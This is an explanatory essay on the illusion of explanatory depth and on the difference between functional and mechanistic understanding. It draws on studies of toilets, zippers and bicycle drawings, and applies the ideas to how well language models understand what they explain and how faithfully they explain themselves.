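# Fluent explanation without mechanistic understanding in language models and the people who evaluate them

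## Explaining how something works and understanding how it works

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to overrate how well they can explain how something works. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named it in 2002, after experiments in which people rated their knowledge of everyday devices, tried to explain them, and then lowered their ratings. The illusion has become more important with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can produce a clear explanation of almost any device on request. The explanation looks the same whether or not anything in the program represents how the device works. The people who evaluate these explanations are also prone to the illusion.

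### A toilet cistern, to its user and to a plumber

The philosopher Stuart Glennan and others define a mechanism minimally as parts that act on one another and whose organisation makes them responsible for some phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) also gives a stricter condition from James Woodward, that an acceptable model of a mechanism must show how the output would vary if we changed one of the parts. Woodward's condition is more useful for testing understanding because it replaces the vague question of whether someone knows how a thing works with specific questions that have right and wrong answers.

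In the common flapper design of a flush toilet, for example, pressing the handle pulls a chain that lifts a rubber flapper off the outlet at the bottom of the tank, and the water drops into the bowl. The flapper floats, so it stays clear of the outlet until the tank has nearly emptied, then settles back and seals it. Meanwhile, a second float sinks with the water level and opens a valve that lets in fresh water. As the tank refills, this float rises and shuts the valve at a set height. An overflow tube carries any excess into the bowl.

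Most people who use a toilet know little about how it works. They know that pressing the handle clears the bowl and that they have to wait for the tank to refill before flushing again. This is functional understanding, which means knowing what a thing is for and how to use it, but not how its parts produce the result. Mechanistic understanding means knowing how the parts interact to produce the result, well enough to predict the effect of a change. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld illustrate the contrast with an alarm clock in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*. The functional explanation for why it beeps is that it does so to wake its owner, while the mechanistic explanation is that a circuit has closed between a power source and a buzzer.

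The difference shows when something breaks. Suppose the toilet hisses all night. Its user can report the noise, and may have learned that jiggling the handle stops it. A plumber can reason that water must be leaving the tank as fast as it enters, and that it has two routes into the bowl, under the flapper or over the top of the overflow tube. The City of Portland's *How to find and fix a toilet leak* gives causes for both. Decayed rubber or a chain of the wrong length can keep the flapper from sealing, and a float set too high lets the water rise until it spills into the tube. The guide's test for silent leaks is to put dye in the tank, leave the toilet unflushed for at least 15 minutes and look for colour in the bowl. Any householder can follow that instruction. It takes mechanistic understanding to work out what it would mean if the dye appeared while the water stood an inch below the top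 of the tube. (The flapper is leaking.)

Functional understanding has the advantage of carrying over from one mechanism to another. Until 2001, British rules required a different kind of cistern, in which the lever forces water over the top of a bent pipe and a siphon then empties the tank. A visitor from Chicago can flush one without instruction. But a plumber who knew only flappers would make mistakes with it, because it has no seal at the outlet to wear out, and a split in one of its internal flaps can stop the flush altogether. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld describe functional explanation as largely independent of mechanism. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that we can predict what an alarm clock will do from its design alone if we assume that it is working properly, an assumption that no longer holds when there is a fault.

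People who give the two kinds of explanation also tend to draw different inferences. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld describe an experiment in which participants read about a plant, the narp, whose speckles were caused by a gene and attracted pollinating butterflies. Participants explained in one sentence why narps have speckles, then judged whether another feature of the speckles, such as high contrast, would appear in other plants. Those who cited the butterflies were more inclined than the others to expect the feature in other plants that attract butterflies, and less inclined to expect it in other plants with the gene. Participants chose their own explanations, so the result is an association, but it suggests that people who think about what something is for pay less attention to how it comes about.

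### What understanding requires

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, but most think it takes more than having a correct explanation. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, repeats a standard case in which a child who hears that faulty wiring caused a fire knows why the fire happened but cannot explain how wiring starts one. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, says the missing element is a grasp of the explanation, which comes down to being able to recognise instances of the properties it mentions. Someone who can recite that worn toilet flappers leak, but could not recognise a worn flapper by the streaks it leaves on the fingers, would not meet that standard.

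Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, treats understanding as an ability. To understand something is to know what depends on what, and a person shows that knowledge by correctly answering what would happen if something were different. A plumber can also show understanding of a cistern by repairing it. Where nobody can intervene, as with a distant star, correct prediction is enough. Science also requires explanation, because scientists have to make their knowledge explicit. The more faults a person can repair, or the more varied the questions she can answer, the deeper her understanding. On this account, explanation is only one of several ways to show understanding, and a person may be able to do one without another. A good plumber may explain badly, and Ylikoski adds that someone may have theoretical understanding without the practical skill. A fair test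 of whether someone can apply an explanation should therefore require inference, not manual skill.

Other philosophers put more weight on what goes on inside the head. Stephen Grimm, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), compares understanding to having a map of causes with movable parts. When the value at one point changes, the mind can follow the change through to the others. That would explain how a car mechanic can make sense of an engine she has never seen before. Ylikoski grants that such an internal model may well produce the ability, but denies that it is the standard for understanding, because we judge whether somebody's model is right by what she can do with it.

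Judging by performance can mislead when the test is narrow. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, imagines a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its behaviour is equally consistent with a rule about pointed ears and a rule about slit pupils, and only an unusual picture, such as one of a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils, could distinguish the two. Budding also cites a real image classifier that identified horses by a watermark. Every horse photograph in its training data carried the mark, as did those in the test, which came from the same collection, so nobody noticed until researchers examined how the program reached its answers. Ylikoski's standard can handle such cases only if the what-if questions go well beyond the familiar ones.

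Ylikoski distinguishes understanding something from the sense of understanding it, which is the feeling of having got it. This feeling gives people the confidence to try things and rewards their curiosity. People also use it to judge when to stop looking for more information. Complete understanding of anything would take too long to acquire, so even an unreliable signal that a person knows enough to get by is useful.

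A feeling of understanding that serves that purpose is weak evidence for either the ability or the internal model. Someone who uses a toilet knows enough to get by, but the feeling doesn't show them where their knowledge stops. It also gives no direct access to the knowledge it is supposed to indicate, and bad explanations can produce it too. Carl Hempel, whose work shaped the modern philosophy of explanation, warned in the 1960s that an answer might satisfy the person who asked and still be useless to science. Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the conspiracy theorist as an example of someone who has plenty of this feeling.

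J. D. Trout drew a more drastic conclusion in 2002. He argued that philosophers should give up the notion of understanding because people are generally overconfident. Ylikoski thinks this goes too far. Critics have disputed the evidence for a general bias, whereas Keil's experiments suggest a specific error in how people assess their explanatory knowledge. If only the sense of understanding is faulty, philosophers can keep the notion of understanding, and the sensible response is to make explanations explicit enough for others to check.

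### How a language model could explain a cistern

A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable weights. It takes in text and estimates how likely each possible next word is. Developers adjust the weights until the estimates fit a huge body of writing. The model produces sentences and whole essays by predicting a word, adding it to the text and predicting again.

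That body of writing contains many explanations of cisterns. A network could continue such an explanation correctly because it has learned how these explanations usually run, or because it has formed some internal counterpart of the float, the valve and the water level, whose states change together as the real ones do. Either would produce a good answer to the ordinary question of how a toilet flushes. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, stress that we can infer little from the training task about how a model carries it out. They conclude from studies of models' internals that shallow shortcuts and more structured representations exist side by side.

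One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained only on written sequences of moves from the board game Othello. It never saw a board or the rules, yet it learned to produce legal moves, even in the quarter of possible games that the researchers had held back from training. They could read the state of each of the 64 squares from the network's internal activity. When they altered the internal record of a disc, the network produced moves that were legal only on the altered board, which is strong evidence that it was using the record. Towards the end of a game, however, the network seemed to rely on this internal board less, and the researchers suspected that it had switched to a simpler rule of thumb. Othello is also a small, closed world with no hidden information, unlike a household device. Still, the case shows that learning to predict sequences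 can produce a working model of what they describe, and it suggests that a network may not always use such a model when it has one.

### Three gaps

A good explanation of a mechanism can therefore sit alongside several different failures, and three of them are easy to confuse.

The explanation-application gap occurs when someone explains a concept or mechanism correctly but fails at tasks that require using it. For example, a student may explain what the float in a toilet tank does but be unable to say what happens if it fills with water and sinks. (The valve stays open and the excess runs down the overflow tube.) To measure the gap, a tester asks for an explanation, checks that it is right, and then sets questions that depend on it. Researchers do this with language models in what they call the potemkin framework. Another kind of test poses an open what-if question that must be answered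 in prose with the whole chain of consequences. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) defines such a task for language models, in which the answer has to keep to the imagined premise, supply the mechanisms in between and follow the effects through several steps. This comes close to what Ylikoski means by understanding, but the answer is itself explanatory prose that somebody has to judge.

A gap between rated and actual understanding is an error in self-assessment. To measure it, researchers ask for a rating and then compare it with performance on a task, such as giving an explanation, making a drawing or answering diagnostic questions. The illusion of explanatory depth is one such gap. With language models, researchers can ask for a confidence figure and check calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. A person can understand something poorly and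 still rate that understanding accurately, for example by admitting to having no idea what is inside a cistern.

A self-explanation is a model's account, in words, of how or why it produced an answer, so it is about the model rather than the thing the answer describes, such as a cistern. Faithfulness is how closely that account matches the process that produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the account seems to a reader. A model may give a wrong answer with an accurate account of the bad reasoning behind it, or a persuasive account that omits whatever drove the answer. People also do the latter, as when a plumber correctly identifies a leaking flapper by its sound but mistakenly credits the dye test.

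Tests of faithfulness commonly change the input and check whether the answer changes as the self-explanation implies. For example, if a model says that certain words decided its answer, removing them should change the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that this method suits language models, whose answers can change when a comma is removed, or stay the same without the decisive words because the model can draw on stored knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead measures whether a self-explanation helps other models predict how the first model will respond to altered inputs. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them, so they do carry information about the model's behavior, though most of those errors remained.

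### The reader's side

An evaluator is a person who judges a model's output, whether as a user, a paid rater or an expert overseer. Ylikoski describes scientists in a similar position, who must assess work in fields they know only shallowly. A scientist cannot tell from her own sense of understanding what a colleague understands, so she relies on indirect signs such as reputation. The most obvious sign of a language model's understanding is the explanation itself, and how convincing a reader finds it depends on what the reader already knows. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning.

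Reading a correct explanation may not be enough either. Myles Burnyeat held that telling people things does not pass on understanding the way it passes on knowledge. Grimm replies that it can if the listener already has the right background. For example, when a late colleague says "traffic", everyone in the room understands the delay. Few readers know enough about the inside of a cistern to understand an explanation of it this way.

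Do language models describe mechanisms well without understanding their causes? And can human evaluators, who overrate their own understanding, tell when a model does this?

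## How people's ratings of their own understanding fall when they explain

Most of the evidence for the illusion of explanatory depth comes from the procedure that Rozenblit and Keil used in 2002. Psychologists have since found the same fall in ratings among children and graduates, and with topics from ballpoint pens to government policies. They disagree about its cause, and some recent experiments suggest that part of the fall has little to do with the device a person has just tried to explain.

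### Rating, explaining and rating again

Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding to show what different ratings meant (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024, *Understanding, fast and shallow*). Without this training, a participant who only knew how to flush a toilet cistern and one who could repair it might both have rated their understanding as 5.

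Participants then rated their understanding of 48 items, including the zipper and the can opener, and wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. Each explanation had to link its steps in a chain of causes. For a zipper, this means explaining how the slider joins the teeth, not just that it does. The slider presses the two rows together at an angle, so that the bump on each tooth enters the hollow of the next tooth in the other row. Once the rows lie flat, the bumps cannot leave the hollows until the slider comes back and its wedge forces the rows apart. Someone who has used zippers for decades may find while writing that she cannot explain why the teeth stay together after the slider has passed.

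After explaining, participants rated their understanding again. They then answered a diagnostic question, which they could get right only by understanding the mechanism, and gave another rating. Finally, they read an expert's explanation and rated how well they had understood the item at the start and how well they understood it now. Their ratings of their current understanding went up, which counts against the idea that the exercise had simply worn down their confidence.

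Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell moderately after they explained. Gaviria and Corredor cite a Cohen's *d* of 0.49, calculated from the second and third studies in the 2002 paper. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 1.7 points, for example, the fall would be about 0.8 of a point on the seven-point scale. Participants came to think that they had understood somewhat less than they had supposed, and the ratings from before and after overlapped a good deal.

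Participants may also have been careless with the first rating because they did not expect to have to back it up. Rozenblit and Keil checked this by warning people that a test would follow. As quoted by the science blog Skeptophilia, they found that the warning made the drop smaller, but "the drop was still significant". Carelessness therefore probably explains part of the original fall.

### Facts, recipes and films

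Rozenblit and Keil tested whether people overestimate their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of other things. They compared it with knowledge of facts such as the names of capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, and narratives such as the plots of films. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms the most. Skeptophilia reports that ratings for capitals also fell after the test, but by much less.

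This comparison is good evidence that people are not equally overconfident about all kinds of knowledge, but the tasks are not equally hard. Someone asked to name the capital of Mongolia succeeds or fails at once, and probably knew beforehand which it would be, whereas an explanation of how a helicopter works can go wrong in many places. Ratings may fall further for mechanisms partly because explaining them is harder, and not only because of something peculiar to causal knowledge.

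*A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a later thesis from the University of Waterloo, reports that participants showed the illusion for familiar film plots, contrary to the 2002 result, but not for common procedures. One possible reason is that a plot is a chain of causes. A person may remember that the detective catches the killer but not how one clue led to the next, just as they may know that a slider closes a zipper but not how. Procedures are different because people carry them out and find out when they miss a step, such as boiling the water when cooking.

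### Why the first rating is too high

Rozenblit and Keil offered several reasons why people would overrate this kind of knowledge in particular. People can mistake what they see for what they know. When they look at a bicycle, they can trace the chain from the pedals to the back wheel, and they think they know this even when they can't see the bicycle. People can also confuse one level of explanation with another. A driver who knows that the brake pedal slows the car, and perhaps that pads grip a disc, can mistake the satisfaction of knowing this much for knowledge of how the pressure gets from the pedal to the pads. Gaviria and Corredor give a similar example from climate science. Someone who can name the natural disasters associated with climate change may feel that she understands it, without knowing how greenhouse gases interact with infrared light.

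It is also hard to tell when an explanation is complete, since almost any step can be broken down further. People rarely have to explain how things such as zippers work, so they have few chances to find the gaps in their knowledge. They get more chances with film plots and recipes, because they tell friends about films and cook for their families.

The evidence that visible parts raise people's ratings of their own understanding is not clear-cut. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, note that Rozenblit and Keil found a strong correlation between people's initial ratings and a device's ratio of visible to hidden parts. But devices that show most of their parts also tend to have fewer of them. A bicycle is simpler than a television, and people may rate their understanding of it higher for that reason alone.

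Zemla and Corral focus mainly on the confusion between functional and mechanistic understanding, which may partly explain the illusion. When someone holding a phone asks how a Bluetooth speaker works, she probably wants to know how to pair it, not how short-range radio waves carry the music. They suggest that people who rate their understanding of a device may likewise be answering the easier question of whether they can use it.

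Rozenblit and Keil had tested a version of this idea with earthquakes, tides and other natural phenomena. Nobody designed these phenomena, so people cannot confuse knowing what they are for with knowing how they work. The illusion still appeared, which suggests that this confusion is not its only cause. It seemed somewhat smaller than for devices, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that the confusion was a small factor.

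Other experiments suggest that the wording of the request affects how far ratings fall. When Adam Alter and colleagues asked people how well they understood how the parts of a ballpoint pen enable it to work, rather than how a ballpoint pen works, people gave lower initial ratings, which left less room for a fall. In a study of political policies, participants who explained how a policy would lead to its effects lowered their ratings of their understanding, while those who listed reasons for the policy did not. Both groups had to write about the policy, so effort alone cannot explain the difference.

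Zemla and Corral tested the idea more directly by leaving out the explanation. They asked 329 undergraduates to rate how well they understood how each of 41 devices works. Half of the students saw photographs of whole devices. The others saw the same devices with their parts exposed, such as a car with its hood open or a stapler in six pieces. Average ratings were 5.37 out of 7 for whole devices and 4.22 for exposed parts. Ratings were lower with the parts exposed for 40 of the 41 devices, and almost the same for the other, a spray bottle.

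That gap of 1.15 points is large for a change of photograph. It also complicates the claim that seeing parts makes people think they understand them. Both could be true if familiar parts, such as the chain a cyclist sees on every ride, make people more confident, while parts few people have seen, such as the inside of a stapler, make them notice how much they had been ignoring. But a stapler in pieces may also just look complicated. In their second experiment, Zemla and Corral replaced the pictures with true-or-false questions about either mechanisms or functions, and didn't tell people whether their answers were right. Those who answered questions about mechanisms again gave lower ratings. If those questions were also harder, the difficulty may have lowered confidence without making anyone think about mechanisms in particular.

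Neither experiment measured what participants actually knew, so the lower ratings after a picture of the parts may be more accurate or may be too low. Participants are also less likely to misread the question in the original procedure, because they first see an example of a detailed mechanistic explanation. Those who still overrate their mechanistic understanding after this training have misjudged their own understanding rather than misread the question.

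People's explanations remained shallow even when Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, led them to encode how the parts of what they were explaining are related. This suggests that people leave out much of the detail because they do not know it, so no prompt would help them retrieve it.

Social pressure may also raise the first rating. In earlier experiments, Gaviria and Corredor had found a larger illusion for topics that people thought they ought to be able to explain. In 2024 they tested whether this depends on quick, intuitive judgment. They recruited 262 college students, excluded seven who did very poorly on the memory and attention tasks, and asked the rest about events in their country's history. Some students made their initial ratings under time pressure while remembering a demanding pattern of dots and some syllables.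 This was meant to keep them from thinking their ratings through.

Neither the social desirability of a topic nor the load had a direct effect on the illusion, so the experiment did not repeat the earlier finding. However, students under heavy load did worse on the memory tasks, and an unplanned analysis found that students who did worse on those tasks showed a larger illusion. Students with higher scores on a test of analytical thinking showed a smaller one. This pattern fits the view that people need spare attention to examine their own knowledge, but it would also appear if some students put little effort into everything, including the memory tasks and the first rating. The authors treat the result as exploratory, and it is weaker evidence than a direct effect of load would have been.

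### Children and experts

In 2004, Candice Mills and Keil gave a version of the task to American second and fourth graders, roughly seven to ten years old. The children lowered their ratings after trying to explain mechanical devices, but not after trying to explain procedures. The pattern is much the same as in adults, and it appears before most children have had much formal teaching about mechanisms, so a half-remembered physics course cannot be the only cause.

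The illusion can persist in educated people. Matthew Fisher and Keil studied people with degrees and, according to Gaviria and Corredor's summary, found that they overestimated their ability to explain subjects in their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics or object-oriented programming, but not everyday subjects such as Wi-Fi or birth control devices. Fisher and Keil attributed this overestimation to forgetting. A physics graduate, for example, remembers having understood why entropy increases but doesn't notice how much of the argument they have forgotten since the exam.

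The obvious way to make up for a lay reader's poor judgment of a language model's explanations is to hire someone trained in the subject, but that person may overrate her own ability to explain the topics she was hired to check. Fisher and Keil measured only how graduates rated their own ability to explain, so she may still judge other people's explanations well. For example, a chemist who has forgotten how to derive an equation may still recognise a wrong one.

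Working scientists may also overestimate their own understanding. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes lay explanations as coarse and full of gaps, then notes that recent views of professional science portray it similarly. He thinks science succeeds because scientists learn to draw on understanding that lies outside their own heads. A scientist can therefore do good work with a shallow grasp of most of what she relies on, but she also has many chances to mistake the field's knowledge for her own.

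An expert can get the right answer without being able to say why it is right. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) describes a case from the 1690s, when somebody asked Isaac Newton which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. Newton calculated the correct answer, but his verbal explanation missed the real reason and would have led to wrong answers on slightly different versions of the problem. A reader who checked only the answer would have had no reason to doubt the explanation. The paper's list of illusions includes the recipient's belief that the person giving an explanation understands the subject well.

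### From zippers to snow

In 2023, Ethan Meyers and colleagues found that after participants tried to explain one thing, they also reported knowing less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. On the usual interpretation of the procedure, a person who tries to explain a zipper lowers her rating because she discovers gaps in her knowledge of zippers, so her rating for how snow forms should not change.

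The Waterloo thesis extends this work with six preregistered experiments and a new analysis of existing data. Participants lowered their ratings for speedometers, for example, after explaining helicopters or zippers. Explaining a zipper cannot reveal a gap in someone's knowledge of speedometers, so discovering specific gaps cannot be the only reason ratings fall.

The thesis proposes that explaining something shows people what they don't understand about it and also temporarily makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things. Suppose someone first rates her understanding of both zippers and snow at 5. After struggling to explain how a zipper works, she lowers her ratings to 3.5 for zippers and 4.5 for snow. On this model, about half a point of the drop for zippers would come from the general loss of confidence, and the remaining point from what she discovered about zippers. Researchers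 who asked her only about zippers would have attributed the whole 1.5-point drop to that discovery.

The thesis's evidence for the specific effect is based on the quality of people's explanations, as scored by ChatGPT. Ratings fell more when there was a wider gap between how well participants thought they understood an item and how well they explained it. This held only for the items they had explained, as expected if people lower their ratings because they failed to explain that particular item. The correlation may be somewhat inflated, though. If a participant accidentally marks a 6 instead of a 5, and the researcher uses that rating to calculate both the gap and the fall, the error tends to make both larger. They would then be correlated even if participants had learned nothing from explaining.

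The last experiment in the thesis added common procedures to the other items in a design that had previously produced the illusion, and participants showed no illusion. Perhaps being able to explain some items restored the confidence that participants lost when they failed to explain others. The added questions cannot have taught anyone how a speedometer works, so the result suggests that the fall in ratings does not measure only the gap between what people believe they know and what they do know.

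This general loss of confidence can be reasonable. Most people know little about the inside of most devices, so someone who fails to explain a zipper has some reason to doubt that she understands locks. But the loss of confidence makes ratings less accurate when people do understand what they are rating, as when a lock-maker lowers her rating for locks because she could not explain snow.

### Regression to the mean

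Part of a fall in ratings can also come from regression to the mean, a statistical artefact that Shiffrin and colleagues discuss alongside the Dunning-Kruger effect (the finding that people who perform badly at a task tend to overrate their performance most). Regression to the mean occurs because every rating is partly due to chance. A participant who would usually rate her understanding of can openers a 5 may rate it a 6 today because she used one at lunch. If she is asked again, that chance influence will probably not recur, so her new rating will tend to be closer to average.

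In the simplest case, where two rounds of ratings have the same average and the same spread, the expected second rating is

average + *r* × (first rating − average),

where *r* is the correlation between the rounds. With an average of 4 and a correlation of 0.7, items that people first rated 6 would come back at 5.4. That is a fall of 0.6 of a point although nobody has explained anything or learned anything. Items that people first rated 2 would rise to 2.6.

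Regression to the mean cannot by itself lower the overall average, because the rises and falls cancel out over the whole set. It becomes a serious problem when researchers select items because a participant rated them highly, or look only at the most confident participants. It matters less when researchers fix the items in advance and average over everyone. It is also a reason to doubt any claim that the most confident people have the most to learn from explaining, since regression alone would make their ratings fall furthest.

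Average ratings can also fall because people tend to give higher ratings the first time they fill in a questionnaire than on later occasions. This would lower ratings for zippers and snow alike, as would a general loss of confidence. Researchers can separate the two explanations with a group that rates everything twice without explaining anything in between. The results for procedures suggest that the questionnaire effect is not the main cause, because participants also rated procedures more than once and those ratings did not fall in the same way.

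### What the change in ratings measures

Neither statistical objection removes the original finding, but each makes it harder to infer the size of the illusion from the size of the fall in ratings. The procedure measures a change in how people rate their own understanding, not how much they understood to begin with. A locksmith might write an excellent account of a lock, notice a detail she cannot explain, and lower her rating from 7 to 6. Her neighbour, who wrongly believes that an electric pump empties his toilet tank, might explain this confidently and keep his rating at 5. Judging by ratings alone, we would conclude that only the locksmith had an illusion of understanding.

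The diagnostic question and the expert's explanation in the original procedure offer some protection against this, since the neighbour would probably change his mind on reading about the flapper. A version that ends with the second rating lacks that check and relies on people noticing for themselves that their explanations have failed, which those who are thoroughly mistaken may be the least likely to do.

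Ratings can also change when knowledge hardly does. Zemla and Corral describe an experiment in which people became more confident that they could land a plane safely after watching a video of a pilot landing one, although a professional pilot called the video useless for that purpose. In other research, people thought they understood a phenomenon better after hearing that scientists understood it. Access to information on the internet had a similar effect. Without some test of what people know, nobody can tell whether these higher ratings or the lower ones people give after explaining are closer to the truth.

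Researchers can narrow the problem by examining the explanations themselves. Wilson and Marsh (2023) had people rate the completeness and accuracy of their own explanations of devices, and also coded how complex the causes in each explanation were. This separates people's opinions of their explanations from the content. But a complex explanation can still be wrong, such as an elaborate account of an electric pump in a toilet that doesn't have one. Scorers also need to understand the device well enough to recognize such errors. The psychologist Rebecca Lawson found a simpler check for one device. She had people draw a bicycle and compared the drawing with a real one.

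## What people get wrong when they draw a bicycle from memory

Drawing a bicycle is a good test of what people know, because a bicycle's working parts are in plain view and nearly everyone has ridden one. In *The science of cycology* (2006), Lawson asked people to complete a sketch of a bicycle from memory, and many drew one that nobody could steer. Even among the participants who cycled rarely or never, 97% had learned to ride and 45% owned a bicycle.

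### Three faults that stop a bicycle working

Participants first rated how well they knew how bicycles work, from 1 (little or nothing) to 7 (thorough knowledge). Lawson calls this functional knowledge, although it is closer to mechanistic understanding. They then received a sketch of the wheels, handlebars and part of the frame, and added the rest of the frame, the pedals and the chain. Next, they tried to pick the correct picture out of four for each of these three parts. Finally, they rated their knowledge again.

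On an ordinary bicycle, the pedals turn a toothed ring between the wheels. The chain connects this ring to a smaller one on the back wheel, so pedalling drives the back wheel while the front wheel stays free to turn with the handlebars. Lawson counted only faults that would seriously impair this arrangement, not wobbly lines.

One error in drawing the frame was to join the front and back wheels with a bar. A rigid bar would keep the front wheel from turning, so the rider couldn't steer. Riders also balance by making small steering corrections, so the bicycle would soon fall over.

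A drawing had a pedal error if the pedals could not drive the chain or did not need to. Pedals that hang from the crossbar, outside the loop of the chain, do not turn anything. Pedals at the centre of the front wheel can turn that wheel directly, as on a child's tricycle, but then the chain has no purpose.

Most people who made a chain error drew the chain round both wheels. This would interfere with steering, because a chain has a fixed length and runs along one side of the bicycle, usually the right. When the rider steers left, the right-hand end of the front axle moves forward, away from the back wheel, and the chain would have to stretch. When she steers right, the chain would go slack. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo describes two other errors in NPR Illinois' *What You Really Know About Bicycles* (2015). In one, the chain runs from the pedals to the front wheel, which would also interfere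 with steering. In the other, it goes round the pedals but neither wheel, so pedalling wouldn't move the bicycle.

### Drawing a bicycle and recognising one

Lawson's first group was 81 psychology undergraduates, prospective students and their parents. Of these, 44% made at least one error in the drawing and 40% chose at least one wrong picture. The table gives the percentage of each group who made each error, first when drawing and then when choosing pictures.

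| Group | Frame | Pedals | Chain | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 non-experts | 12 / 26 | 7 / 4 | 36 / 28 | 44 / 40 |
| 94 non-experts told to think about function | 23 / 46 | 11 / 5 | 50 / 43 | 60 / 55 |
| 68 cycling experts | 3 / 7 | 4 / 1 | 6 / 9 | 9 / 13 |

Poor drawing skill cannot explain most of the errors, because people did only slightly better when they had to point to a picture instead of drawing one.

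The overall figures understate how much the pictures helped. In *The Science of Cycology*, a web page that shares the paper's title, Lawson explains that many people were so unsure of the frame that they left it out of their drawings, which she did not count as an error. They could not leave it out when they had to choose a picture, and frame errors roughly doubled. For the pedals and chain, choosing was a little easier than drawing.

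Luck could account for some of that advantage, since a blind guess among four pictures is right a quarter of the time. If everyone in the first group who did not know where the chain goes had guessed blindly, the 28% of wrong choices would mean that about 37% did not know, almost the same as the 36% who drew it wrongly. But many probably had a definite wrong idea rather than no idea, because the same loop round both wheels kept appearing in the drawings.

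The experts, 88% of whom cycled at least once a week, made far fewer errors, so the task was not too difficult or confusing for someone who knew bicycles well.

### The hint, and the difference between men and women

Lawson suspected that the first group had concentrated on drawing an attractive bicycle instead of a working one. She therefore told the second group that their drawing ability did not matter and asked them to think about what the pedals and chain do, why the frame has its shape and how a rider steers. Even so, 60% made a drawing error and 55% chose a wrong picture.

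The hint probably did not cause the increase. Lawson attributes most of it to the larger share of women in the second group, where they were 67 of the 91 people who gave their sex, compared with 43 of 80 in the first. In the first group, 65% of women and 22% of men made a drawing error, compared with 75% and 25% in the second. With the same proportion of women as the first group, about 52% of the second group would have made a drawing error. That is still no improvement on the first group, and neither sex did better with the hint.

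Men may have done better partly because they had more practice. They reported slightly more cycling than women in the first two groups, and more repairs in all three. But the 18 women in the expert group, 28% of whom made a drawing error, did no better than the non-expert men, who cycled much less. Lawson concludes that experience is not the whole explanation and suggests that men may understand objects better in general, because of either upbringing or innate differences.

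Her study cannot establish this, because it tested only one device and people's reports of their experience may miss years of childhood cycling. Eighteen women are also too few to show that female experts and male non-experts know equally little. On her web page, Lawson says that similar tests with rowing boats and cranes showed no clear sex differences, which counts against a general male advantage. The safer conclusion is that the men in these samples knew more about the layout of a bicycle, for reasons the study did not identify.

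### What failing taught people

People who had just drawn an unworkable bicycle hardly changed how they rated their own knowledge. The average rating fell from 4.6 to 4.5 in the first group and from 4.2 to 4.0 in the second, and neither change was statistically significant. The experts' average rose significantly, from 5.4 to 5.6. These small shifts were in the right direction, so people may have had some sense of how they had done. Ratings fall much further when people write explanations in Rozenblit and Keil's procedure.

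People who initially rated their knowledge more highly tended to make fewer errors, with a correlation of −0.43 in the first group and −0.36 in the second. If the task had shown people their mistakes, their second ratings should have matched their errors more closely. The correlations for the second ratings were −0.48 and −0.32, so there was no consistent improvement.

One likely reason is that nobody told the participants what they had got wrong. People writing an explanation may notice when they run out of things to say, but a drawing with the chain round both wheels has nothing obviously missing. A few people did find the problem themselves, including one who commented, "I did not think long enough about the front wheel turning."

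Later versions of the task have given mixed results. In *Exploring the Illusion of Understanding in Small Transactive Memory Systems*, Rozenberg (2021) tested 46 people online and found a small but significant fall in their self-rated understanding, from 4.74 to 4.39. Participants made an average of one drawing error out of a possible three. But before rating themselves again, they had also worked through a second drawing and the pictures with a partner, so their own first attempt may not have caused the fall.

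Riordan (2023), in *Common Knowledge*, gave 76 people a barer sketch that showed only the two wheels. Average self-ratings rose from 6.64 to 7.04 on a ten-point scale, although 32 of the 38 pairs made at least one error between them. Riordan suggests that people with so little to work from may have aimed only to draw something that looked like a bicycle, and thought they had succeeded when it did. If so, a drawing can make people more confident in a mistaken idea.

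Drawing can also make people much less confident. In *The Apple of the mind's eye*, Blake, Nazarian and Castel (2015) asked students to draw the Apple logo. In one experiment, 26 students rated their confidence that they could draw it accurately at 8.58 out of 10 on average, but rated their finished drawings at 5.54. The later ratings also matched the quality of the drawings better.

The difference from Lawson's result may lie partly in the question. The students rated the same thing they then tried to do, whereas a person can draw a bicycle badly and still believe that she knows how one works. The logo may also make doubt harder to avoid, because anyone drawing it has to decide which side the bite is on and which way the leaf points, and may then realise that she does not know. Someone who draws a bicycle chain round both wheels may never notice that there was a choice to make.

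### Missing knowledge, or a layout that nobody needs to remember

Lawson's participants may not have known how the pedals move a bicycle or that its front wheel must be free to steer. Or they may have forgotten a layout they could have checked by glancing at a bicycle.

The second reading draws on vision research. In *Solving the "real" mysteries of visual perception*, O'Regan (1992) proposed that the outside world serves as a kind of external memory, which people consult by moving their eyes. On this view, the feeling of having a rich picture of the world is a kind of illusion, which arises because people can immediately see whatever detail they look for. This may help explain Rozenblit and Keil's point that people mistake what they can see for what they know.

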